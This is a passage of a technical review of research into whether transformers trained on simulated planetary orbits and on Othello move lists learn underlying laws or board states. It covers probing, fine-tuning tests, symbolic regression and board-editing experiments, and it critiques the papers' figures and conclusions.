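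The oracle in this test predicted the force at each point from the two training points with the most similar true states. PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples, so the examples and the search method were sufficient. However, the oracle had the advantage of receiving the masses, which the network had to infer from positions. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, but the force is proportional to it, and the simulated planets' masses varied by a factor of 10,000. The two labelled points in each test system could in principle supply the missing factor.

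A variant of the experiment addresses this worry better. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their positions therefore reveal both masses. The network still did poorly on the inductive bias probe, and the formula for its force predictions was m₁/eʳ.

The researchers also tried three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the sun at the origin, and the force at ten of them, described only as an "outcome". It had to fill in the rest. In the example they print, the planet is 26.99 AU from the sun at the first labelled point, where the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. At the last point it is 25.62 AU away, so the inverse-square law gives

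2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × (26.99/25.62)² ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵.

The masses don't matter here because they stay the same throughout an orbit. Even so, most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not yield Newton's law. Language models like these can state the law when asked, so the test measured whether they would use it without being told that it applied. The test covered five solar systems and used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

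### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) attributes the failure to two design choices, the bins and the long context.

A network that receives coordinates as bins has to learn which bins are neighbours, because each bin is represented by a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is random before training. Liu and colleagues examined the embeddings in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The best linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. In smaller experiments on sine waves, their fitted trend implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map of the bins.

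They call the poor map a deal breaker for learning gravity, which seems too strong because the same network predicted positions almost perfectly. Its later layers must have made good use of whatever the embeddings contained.

Feeding in coordinates as plain numbers removes the need to learn a map, but small errors build up as the network continues from its own predictions, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with imperfect ones. With well-chosen noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tested. But precise force values appeared in the activations only after they also shortened the context.

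They compared networks that could use the last 100 positions with networks that could use only the last two. The table shows the approximate R² of linear probes at the best layer for each quantity. The ellipse quantities are the lengths of the ellipse's axes and a vector that points to where the planet comes closest to the sun.

| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
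| Gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The reason is easiest to see for short time steps. If **x**(t) is the planet's position, the next position is approximately

**x**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**x**(t) − **x**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²,

where the acceleration **a**(t) is −GM**x**(t)/r³ and M is the sun's mass. A network that receives only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration to get the next one. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse to the past and continue along it. This also averages out noise, which is how Liu and colleagues explain why the networks with long contexts predicted better.

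An ellipse is a symbolic law too. Kepler's version gives the distance as

r = A(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos θ),

where A is half the ellipse's long axis, e is its eccentricity (0 for a circle and closer to 1 for a more elongated orbit) and θ is the angle from the closest approach. For one planet and a fixed sun this is exact. Vafa and colleagues even generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a chosen time. A network could therefore predict their data perfectly without computing a force. It would go wrong once planets pulled on each other noticeably, which never happened in training.

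The result for short contexts also needs care. Rearranging the equation for the next position gives

**a**(t) ≈ (**x**(t + Δt) − 2**x**(t) + **x**(t − Δt))/Δt².

Two of these positions are the network's inputs and the other is its output. A linear probe can find the force's components in any accurate predictor whose activations hold all three positions, at least when the steps are short. For this reason, Li and colleagues' criteria for a world model exclude quantities that can be read directly from the output. The strength of the force is not a linear function of the positions, so the high R² for strength is better evidence than the result for the components.

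GM was also the same in every simulated system, so the experiment can't show whether a network learns how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues did not fit formulas to the activations or repeat the fine-tuning tests. They acknowledge that a probe finds only what a researcher already knows to look for.

### Measuring without fine-tuning

In the same month, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argued that the test was at fault, because fine-tuning changes a network's weights and so may destroy the structure it is meant to reveal. The paper's alternative, PhyIP (Non-Invasive Physical Probe), keeps the weights fixed. It trains a linear probe to predict a physical quantity at the next time step from the network's activations, using the same coefficients at every step. The researchers test the probe on simulations with parameters outside the training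 range, then run symbolic regression on its outputs.

A replication of the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size used 50 out-of-distribution test sets to compare several ways of obtaining the force.

| Method | Average error | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw positions | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations (PhyIP) | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen activations | 22.5% | 0.88 |
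| Separate linear probe for each time step | 12.1% | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The frozen activations thus contained much more usable information about force than the fine-tuned network's predictions suggested. For Jupiter, those predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so they reversed attraction and repulsion. PhyIP also failed on some planets, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and an error of about 70% for Uranus.

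Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights most in the deeper layers, by about 10%, and that the activations there bore little resemblance to the original ones. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance fell by about 0.15, while those with mass held steady. A drop of that size is a weakening, though the researchers call it erasure. They attribute it to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had a mass of exactly 1. The probe's 10,000 examples came from the full training range, so the comparison between probing and fine-tuning may not be even.

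Narrow data also doesn't explain the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained them after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems with a wide range of stars. It could still explain the result of the test on our own solar system.

#### What the formulas contain

Internò and colleagues report recovering the inverse-square law from the frozen network. They generated seven candidate formulas for its force readings and print three:

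- F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16)
- F ≈ sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48))
- F ≈ 0.1/r² + sin(…)

In the first formula, the force grows with distance, from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.79 at r = 10. It also grows over that range in the second. Only the last formula contains 1/r², and the researchers treat its sine term, which depends on distance and the star's mass, as residual noise. But the inverse-square term falls from 0.1 at r = 1 to 0.001 at r = 10, so the sine term could easily outweigh it over most of the training range. The inverse-square term also contains neither mass. The last formula is therefore far from m₁m₂/r², although the researchers found that it predicted force much better than the one from the fine-tuned network.

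#### Energy in fluids

The same paper applies PhyIP to networks that predict the next state of a simulated gas, with the aim of recovering the gas's total internal energy, roughly its heat energy. In a turbulent layer of gas, the best network's probe had a correlation of 0.83 with the true energy. Symbolic regression gave E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure, while the correct formula is E = 1.5P.

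However, pressure was one of the network's inputs, so the energy at a point is 1.5 times a number the network received, apart from whatever changes in one time step. A linear probe on the raw inputs did much worse, with a correlation of 0.32, and Internò and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that the network's computation contributed to the result. But PhyIP used the same few coefficients at every point in the gas, while the raw-input probe had a separate coefficient for each of 65,536 numbers and only nine simulations to learn from. A raw-input probe with shared coefficients could have expressed the correct formula directly.

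For the outer layers of a red supergiant star, the formula was E ≈ 1.45P + 0.42ρv², where ρ is density and v is the speed towards or away from the star's centre. The extra term resembles kinetic energy, which is not part of internal energy. The researchers defend the term by pointing out that it has the right physical units. But their search penalised formulas with the wrong units, so having the right units is not independent evidence for the term.

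They also claim that physical quantities become linearly readable when a network predicts well. The supergiant results fit this only loosely. The table shows the four networks' errors on their prediction task and the energy probes' errors.

| Network | Prediction error | Error in energy readings |
|---|---|---|
| UNetConvNext | 0.02 | 18.2% |
| TFNO | 0.04 | 92.5% |
| FNO | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| UNetClassic | 0.09 | 25.6% |

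UNetClassic was the worst predictor but had the second most readable energy. The architecture seems to matter at least as much as the accuracy.

In a simulated supernova, every network predicted badly, with errors of 0.30 to 0.40, and PhyIP's correlation with the true energy was never much above 0.2. Symbolic regression on PhyIP's readings returned 0.35 − 0.06/(P + 0.2), which has no physical meaning. More flexible probes reached higher correlations (0.48 for a nonlinear probe and 0.64 for separate linear probes at each time step), but their average errors were still 125% and 93%. Fine-tuning a whole network reduced the error to 18%, compared with 140% for PhyIP. Internò and colleagues conclude that the network learned the energy during fine-tuning and had not already learned it. This is their best evidence against using fine-tuned accuracy to measure what a network had learned before, because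 here it would have hidden a failure.

### Do force predictions transfer?

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (November 2026), Christou, Kar and colleagues returned to fine-tuning and tried to make it work better. They trained several versions of a transformer on 100,000 simulated orbits, keeping the bins and the long context. Some versions also learned to predict a physical quantity, such as force or angular momentum (which stays constant along an orbit). Others predicted displacements relative to the star instead of absolute positions. The researchers also added temporal training, which taught the network to predict how its own activations would change as a planet moved.

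The researchers then fine-tuned each version to predict force, using 25 labelled points per orbit for the orbits of eight planets at two time intervals. They tested the result, without further training, on the same orbits and on altered ones. The table gives the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, where 1 means they point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

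| Version | Original orbits | Eccentricity set to 0.45 | Star's mass doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Plain, with angular momentum | 0.363 | 0.223 | 0.347 |
| Plain, with force | 0.280 | 0.151 | 0.215 |
| Relative | 0.373 | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| Relative, with temporal training | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.413 |

The last version did best in all three conditions, so the training method affects how well force predictions transfer. But even on the original orbits, its score was equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees. The task was also easier than learning Newton's law, because gravity always points towards the star, regardless of the masses or how force depends on distance.

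Vector error, which also reflects the force's strength, gave mixed results. When all orbits were pooled, the version that best predicted the force's direction had a larger error than the plain one (0.66 against 0.45, where predicting no force would score 1). When the error was averaged orbit by orbit, that version's error was smaller than the plain one's but still very large (19.6 against 112). All these figures come from a single training run of each version.

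Another check shows that a modest cosine can mean little. Christou and colleagues took a version trained with force labels and, on one selected orbit, replaced its predictions with their average, a single fixed vector. The cosine rose slightly, from 0.373 to 0.388.

The row for the version trained with force labels is relevant to the earlier dispute. This version did worse than the plain one, although it should have had an advantage if fine-tuning reliably brought out what a network had already learned. Perhaps fine-tuning is a poor way to do this, as Internò and colleagues argue, or perhaps the network never learned force properly despite the labels. The fixed-arrow result makes the second explanation plausible.

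Christou and colleagues also trained linear probes on frozen activations, much as PhyIP does, but the probes could barely predict acceleration. In the four relative versions they tested, including two with an extra component for interactions between bodies, the normalised error in acceleration was about 0.99 and the cosines were about 0.2. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

Several differences might explain the conflict with PhyIP. These networks learned from a hundredth as many systems and predicted displacements. Internò and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best results on their test sets, which favours their method somewhat. The acceleration target is also difficult because its magnitude varies more than 10,000-fold between orbits of 0.3 and 32 AU, and the closest orbits dominate the error. But this variation would not explain the low cosines, because a cosine depends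 only on direction.

A last experiment tested whether the networks treated each planet's motion separately by adding a second planet that exerted no force on the first. The first planet's true orbit stayed the same, but the relative version's squared error for that planet rose from 0.66 to about 5.0, no better than assuming that the planet had stopped. The plain version's error rose from 5.5 to 197. This was a severe test because the networks were trained on only one planet at a time, but Newton's law, applied to each pair of star and planet, would still have predicted the orbit correctly.

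### Could the probe be returning the law it was given?

A more basic objection to PhyIP than conflicting results is that the experimenters train its probe on the true force, which they calculate with Newton's law. If the probe succeeds, its outputs approximate the true force, so a formula fitted to them will tend to resemble Newton's law no matter how the network works.

Suppose a network's activations include 1/r, 1/r³ and other curved functions of distance, but not 1/r². Over a limited range, a weighted sum of these functions can closely approximate 1/r², and a probe trained to predict the force will find the right weights. If the experimenters had instead calculated the labels from a made-up law in which force falls off as 1/r^2.5, the probe might have found weights that fit that law, and symbolic regression would have returned it.

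Internò and colleagues' own theory strengthens this worry. They derive an upper limit on the probe's error that depends on the network's prediction error and on how curved the physical quantity is. The activations of an accurate network determine the planet's next displacement roughly linearly, and over a short step, the change in any smooth quantity is roughly linear in that displacement. A linear probe can therefore read the change from the activations. This argument doesn't depend on how the network arrived at the displacement, so it applies equally to a network that fits ellipses.

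The controls answer part of the objection. On orbits, the probe did far better on activations than on raw positions, so the network had transformed its inputs into something closer to the force. The probe also worked on systems outside its training range, which rules out simple memorisation. Probes can also fail even when given the true labels. PhyIP failed on the supernova, although the supernova's energy follows a more complicated rule that may be harder to read from any network. Similar linear probes failed in Christou and colleagues' networks.

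The paper lacks three useful comparisons. The first would apply the same probe to an untrained transformer, whose random weights also produce many curved functions of the input. Vafa and colleagues included an untrained transformer in their tests on the walker. It scored 0.27 for treating equal positions alike and 0.74 for telling different ones apart, against 0.48 and 0.68 after training, so training improved only the first score. The second comparison would train the probe on random labels to see how much it can fit by itself. The third and most direct would train it on labels computed from false laws, such as 1/r or 1/r³. If the probe predicted those labels just as accurately, the 1/r² in the formula would have come from the labels.

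Without these comparisons, the frozen-probe results support only the claim that force is easier to read from a transformer trained on orbits than from the raw positions. They don't show that the network itself is biased toward an inverse-square law.

### Where the dispute stands

According to all four papers, accurate prediction doesn't show that a network has learned the underlying law. None of them recovered m₁m₂/r² from a transformer trained only to predict positions.

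Some of the disagreement between these papers is about how to describe similar numbers. Internò and colleagues present PhyIP's correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, as a successful recovery. Liu and colleagues found a slightly higher R² of about 0.9 for force in their networks with long contexts, but described it as only partial. Christou and colleagues' near-zero readings do conflict with these results, and only an experiment that uses the same networks, targets and layers could resolve the conflict.

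The researchers also disagree about what it means to contain a law. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has a world model if it generalises from that model when it learns something new. One of the researchers set a very high standard in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, saying that a system would need a world model to adapt to any possible task. Internò and colleagues look for quantities already present before any adaptation. A network could pass the second test but fail the first if it holds information about force but doesn't use it in new tasks. It might not use it to predict orbits either. None of the four papers tested whether altering the force signal in a network's activations changes the predicted orbit.

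## What has been found inside networks trained on Othello?

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if the new disc goes on an empty square and traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the player with more discs wins.

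With planets, researchers could disagree about whether a network should contain forces or ellipses. In Othello the state is simply the contents of each square and whose turn it is, so they can check any record of it square by square. The networks receive only a list of moves, such as "D3, C5", in which each name is an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that there is a board. The law is also short. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, define any game of this kind by three parts,

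g = (B₀, V, U),

where B₀ is the starting board, V gives the legal moves on a board, and U turns a board and a move into the next board. U is the transition rule, like δ for the walker on a line. For Othello, all three parts fit on a card.

### A board inside a move predictor

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93% before. Memorised games don't explain this, because another copy trained on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

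The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer of their own, were wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of the random network. The nonlinear probes were therefore not working out the board from the moves by themselves, a possibility that the frozen-probe experiments on orbits left open.

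To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game had led to such a board, so the right moves could not have come from memorized positions.

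### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variables. The failure had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form. On the same network, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when discs were labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, compared with only about 75% when discs were labelled black or white.

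A little algebra shows how the labels can matter so much. Let c be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square. Let p be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Then

m = p × c

is 1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. If the activations hold m and p, a linear probe can read m. But it can't recover c, which equals p × m, because a linear function adds its inputs and never multiplies them. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product. Both sets of labels contain the same information once it is clear whose turn it is, yet one looks simple and the other looks complicated.

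The choice of variables also affects the law. Labeling discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white makes the rule for legal moves the same for both players, so the rule doesn't need to include whose turn it is. But it adds a step to the update rule, because every disc's label swaps when the turn passes.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified editing by adding a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the activations at every layer. The network averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they removed a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

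A figure like 99.6% still needs a baseline, since the list of moves gives away much of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier that received only simple facts about each square, such as whether anyone had played there, who had, and how long ago. It did not compute flips, and it still got about 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe, at 74.5% in this study, did worse than that. To compare probes, Garg calculates the share of the remaining gap that each one closes:

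(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy).

The linear mine/yours probe closes 92% of the gap. This is good evidence that the network computes the flips, since the baseline lacked only that information.

### A board that the network ignores

A probe can also find a board that plays no part in the predictions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions of the network, down to a single layer. Even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from it. When the researchers edited this internal board, the predictions changed to match in a four-layer network but not in the one-layer networks.

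Probes read the board from the first layer with about 91% accuracy in the eight-layer network and similar accuracy in the one-layer networks. That closes only about half the gap between Garg's baseline and perfect accuracy, so the unused board was also a rough one. But edits also had no effect in the last two layers of the eight-layer network, where the probes were 99.5% accurate. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished using the board by then and that the information just remains in the activations.

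### The board as a formula

A linear probe describes the board as a list of 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three contents. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced the list with a formula. They gave each square s a vector **r**ₛ and each content c (mine, yours or empty) a vector **f**꜀. A linear map turns the activations into a matrix B, and the score for content c on square s is

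**r**ₛᵀ B **f**꜀.

The highest score gives the content of the square. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each content, the formula was 99% accurate. For the editing test, the researchers changed B as if one square had different contents and translated the change back into activations. They found almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when they edited several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for every edit in every position, so these results may be somewhat better than a fixed strength would give.

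The formula has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Much of this saving comes from redundancy in the probe. Only the differences between its three scores for a square matter, so it needs just two directions per square, or 65,536 parameters in total. The formula is about 14% smaller than that. It shows that the record has a regular structure of squares and contents, but it is not much shorter than a list, and it describes only the state.

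Finding the board state inside a network does not reveal the game's rules, as Chawla and colleagues showed by training networks on two games at once. One variant of Othello flips only the outermost discs of a trapped line, and another removes trapped discs from the board. Directions that a probe learned from one game could edit the board of the other almost as well as that game's own directions. A third variant kept the ordinary rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The two sets of directions then looked unrelated, with an average cosine of about 0.03, but rotating one set to match the other raised it to 0.98. Matching random directions in the same way gives 0.68. A network can therefore use much the same format for boards that obey different rules.

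### From the state to the rules

One rule that is easy to find is that a square outside the centre is empty if and only if its name does not appear in the list of moves, because discs change colour but never leave the board. Nanda and colleagues traced how the network applies this rule. Attention heads in the first layer, which copy information between positions in the list, pass on which squares players have used. For each used square, they write a vector that points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine of −0.86. After this step, the probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

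Ownership is much harder to compute. The obvious method is to start from B₀ and apply U once for every move, but this can take 60 sequential steps, since each flip may depend on earlier ones. The network has only eight layers and cannot loop, so it must compute the board in some other way. However accurate the network is, the card of rules therefore cannot be an explanatorily faithful description of it.

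In 2024, researchers who examined the network neuron by neuron found many local shortcuts. One neuron in an early layer follows roughly this rule: if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is correct when the new disc has trapped discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owned B4 and C4, so the neuron sometimes marks them wrongly, and later layers have to correct the errors. The rule also covers only those squares, so other parts of the network have to handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

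The group found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. Many neurons in later layers activate when particular lines of discs make a particular square legal. Their best guess was that the network adds up many rules that are usually right instead of using a single algorithm for Othello, although they could not exclude a compact algorithm working alongside those rules.

### Finding the rules automatically

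Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated this search. They ran the network on 6,000 games and recorded each neuron's activation and 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each square was mine, theirs or empty, which square the last move used, and which discs it flipped. They then fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which is a series of up to four yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted activation. Each branch that ends in a high activation gives a readable rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. A neuron can have several such rules, any of which is enough to activate it.

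In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The trees fit better in layers 5 and 6, where the network seems to select moves, than in the earlier layers that compute the board state.

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons in whole layers with the trees' outputs, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Performance fell sharply when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations. So the trees capture much of what these neurons contribute.

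The other, more specific test used two patterns for each square that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. The researchers switched off the neurons whose rules mentioned one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

| Effect on the move | Named pattern, all 60 squares | Other pattern, all 60 squares | Named pattern, 48 outer squares | Other pattern, 48 outer squares |
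|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effect is larger for the named pattern in every row, as the rules predict. Singh and colleagues summarise the difference as five- to tenfold, but that applies only to the stricter thresholds on the 48 outer squares. The average fall in probability is only about twice as large. After the researchers switched off every neuron whose rule named the pattern, roughly two thirds of the moves on those squares kept more than a tenth of their probability, so other parts of the network must support the same moves.

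### Rules on a card and rules in neurons

A program for Othello needs about a dozen lines of code, and the same code works for every square. From the chosen square, it checks each of the eight directions, counts the opponent's discs, and flips them if the row ends in one of the player's own discs.

A network without a loop has to represent the rule case by case. Each combination of playable square, direction and possible number of trapped discs has its own pattern that makes a move legal, for a total of 960 patterns. This list is already far longer than the program, though a reader who noticed the repetition could combine the patterns into one rule.

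The rules from the decision trees are even longer. A tree with four levels can contain up to 15 questions and 16 predicted values, so the 913 trees, which cover less than half the neurons in one layer, could contain 13,695 questions and 14,608 values. The trees also do not replace each neuron's 512 output weights, which determine how its activation affects the rest of the network. Those weights add another 467,456 numbers.

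Some of this length might be unnecessary if neurons for different squares were shifted copies of one another, but Singh and colleagues fitted each tree separately and did not check for this. The neuron for A4 is evidence against such repetition, because its rule is tied to one place and leaves out conditions that a general rule would need. A short program can predict nearly all of the network's legal moves, but descriptions of how the network computes them are so far long and incomplete.

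### Where the network departs from the game

A faithful description of the network has to include its mistakes. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate from 2022 doesn't show this because it counts only the network's top choice, averaged over whole games. The network also makes more mistakes after a pass, which it has to infer because passes don't appear in the list of moves. Garg found that its top choice was legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall.

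Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves into three kinds: moves to an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds. They also built a detector that needs no labels and measures only how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It scored an illegal move higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They have not yet tested whether changing these signals makes the network break a particular rule, so the results don't show how the network enforces legality.

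Near the end of the game, the network also seems to take a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct set of legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves when the board is nearly full, so the network may not need to compute who owns every disc. Yet when they edited the network's internal board in late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network appears to use the shortcut alongside its internal board rather than in place of it.

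The training games also matter. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa's group found that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have this problem. Random play reaches many more kinds of position, so a network is less likely to learn patterns that work only in familiar games.

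### Other kinds of network

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2,000 games, the versions not pretrained on language had error rates of 36% to 74%. Pretraining on language often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates after full training were between about 3% and 6%. Two moves with error rates under 0.1% each would give a combined rate below 0.2%, so the longer task must involve some further difficulty.

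Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' activations by finding a linear map from one model's activations to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity was about 0.69 to 0.97, which they take as stronger evidence for a world model than probes had provided. This seems too generous, because the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and models at that stage still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on random games. The models were also all given the same lists of moves, which could make their activations similar even if they didn't represent a board. The low error rates show that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but the edits and probes on the original network are much better evidence about how one of them does it.

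### Does the network use the board to learn something new?

Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to Othello as well as to orbits and the walker. The procedure was the same as for the walker, with boards in place of positions, and its two scores have names. R-IB measures how well the network respects state by giving the same label to sequences that lead to the same board. D-IB measures how well it distinguishes state by giving different labels to sequences that lead to different boards. In symbols, before rescaling,

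R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

where m(x) is the label that the fine-tuned network gives to sequence x, φ(x) is the board it leads to, and P is the probability over pairs of sequences and random labellings. After rescaling, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are necessary, since a network that gave every sequence the same label would respect state perfectly and distinguish nothing.

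The table compares networks already trained to predict moves with networks that started the labelling task from random weights. The RNN, like the LSTM, is an older design with a running memory. Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
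| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training the transformer to predict moves did not change its R-IB but lowered its D-IB. This appears to conflict with the evidence that such networks represent the board.

The test covers only a narrow part of the game. It uses 210 ten-move openings, which all contain the same moves in different orders, and the shorter sequences that begin them. Keeping the moves the same is meant to detect networks that track only which squares players have used. But the shorter sequences don't all contain the same moves, so such a network could still distinguish many of them. This might help explain why an untrained transformer did so well. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's D-IB rose to 0.853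 and its R-IB fell to 0.578.

In a more practical test in the same paper, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about the board, and the trained transformer did better on all three.

| Question | Untrained transformer | Trained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
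| Does Black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on moves clearly helped the transformer with questions about the board, although its inductive bias scores did not improve. The paper argues that higher scores usually go with better performance on such questions. It combines the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with performance, but omits their signs. Recalculating the three correlations with prediction loss from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, to within rounding, but networks with higher combined scores had larger losses, which is the opposite of what the paper argues. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, which had a combined score of about 23 and the worst result on edge discs. At the least, these correlations don't support using the scores to predict how well a network will transfer.

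### Wrong boards with the right moves

Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks generalise from something coarser than the exact board, grouping boards by their legal next moves. To test this, they split D-IB by whether two different boards have the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same, and the other four networks showed the same pattern.

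In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board after a sequence of moves. Mamba networks in particular often got some discs wrong, but their incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the true ones.

This can happen because many discs don't affect which moves are legal. Suppose a row contains an empty square, then an opponent's disc, then a disc X, then one of the player's discs. A move to the empty square is legal whoever owns X, because it traps two discs if X is the opponent's and one if X is the player's. A network that gets X wrong can still predict this move correctly, and training penalises only wrong predictions.

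The divided scores have another possible explanation, though. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike than boards with different legal moves, so a network that used the full board might also confuse similar boards after seeing only 100 examples. Comparing pairs of boards that differ by the same number of discs would help separate these explanations.

### A messy world model or just enough of one?

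One reading of these results is that the network has a real world model with a messy update rule. It keeps a nearly complete board in a regular format, and its moves change as they should when researchers edit that board, even to positions that legal play could never reach. Only the computation that fills in the board is messy, because eight layers have to compute the result of up to 60 updates. On this reading, the state can already be extracted, and the difficulty is finding a short and faithful version of U.

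The other reading is that the network computes just enough of the board to choose a move. The local shortcuts, the early appearance of legal moves late in the game, and the cases where the board is wrong but the moves are right all fit this reading. A transformer can also leave out parts of the board at one step because the full list of moves remains available at every later step. An RNN has only its running memory, so a disc missing from that memory may cause an error later.

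For the transformer trained on 20 million random games, the first reading fits the probes better. If errors on different squares were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would make about 77% of boards correct on all 64 squares, which is more accuracy than a network would need just to find the legal moves. The second reading may fit better for networks with less training or a narrower range of games, since the wrong boards came from networks trained on one million games.

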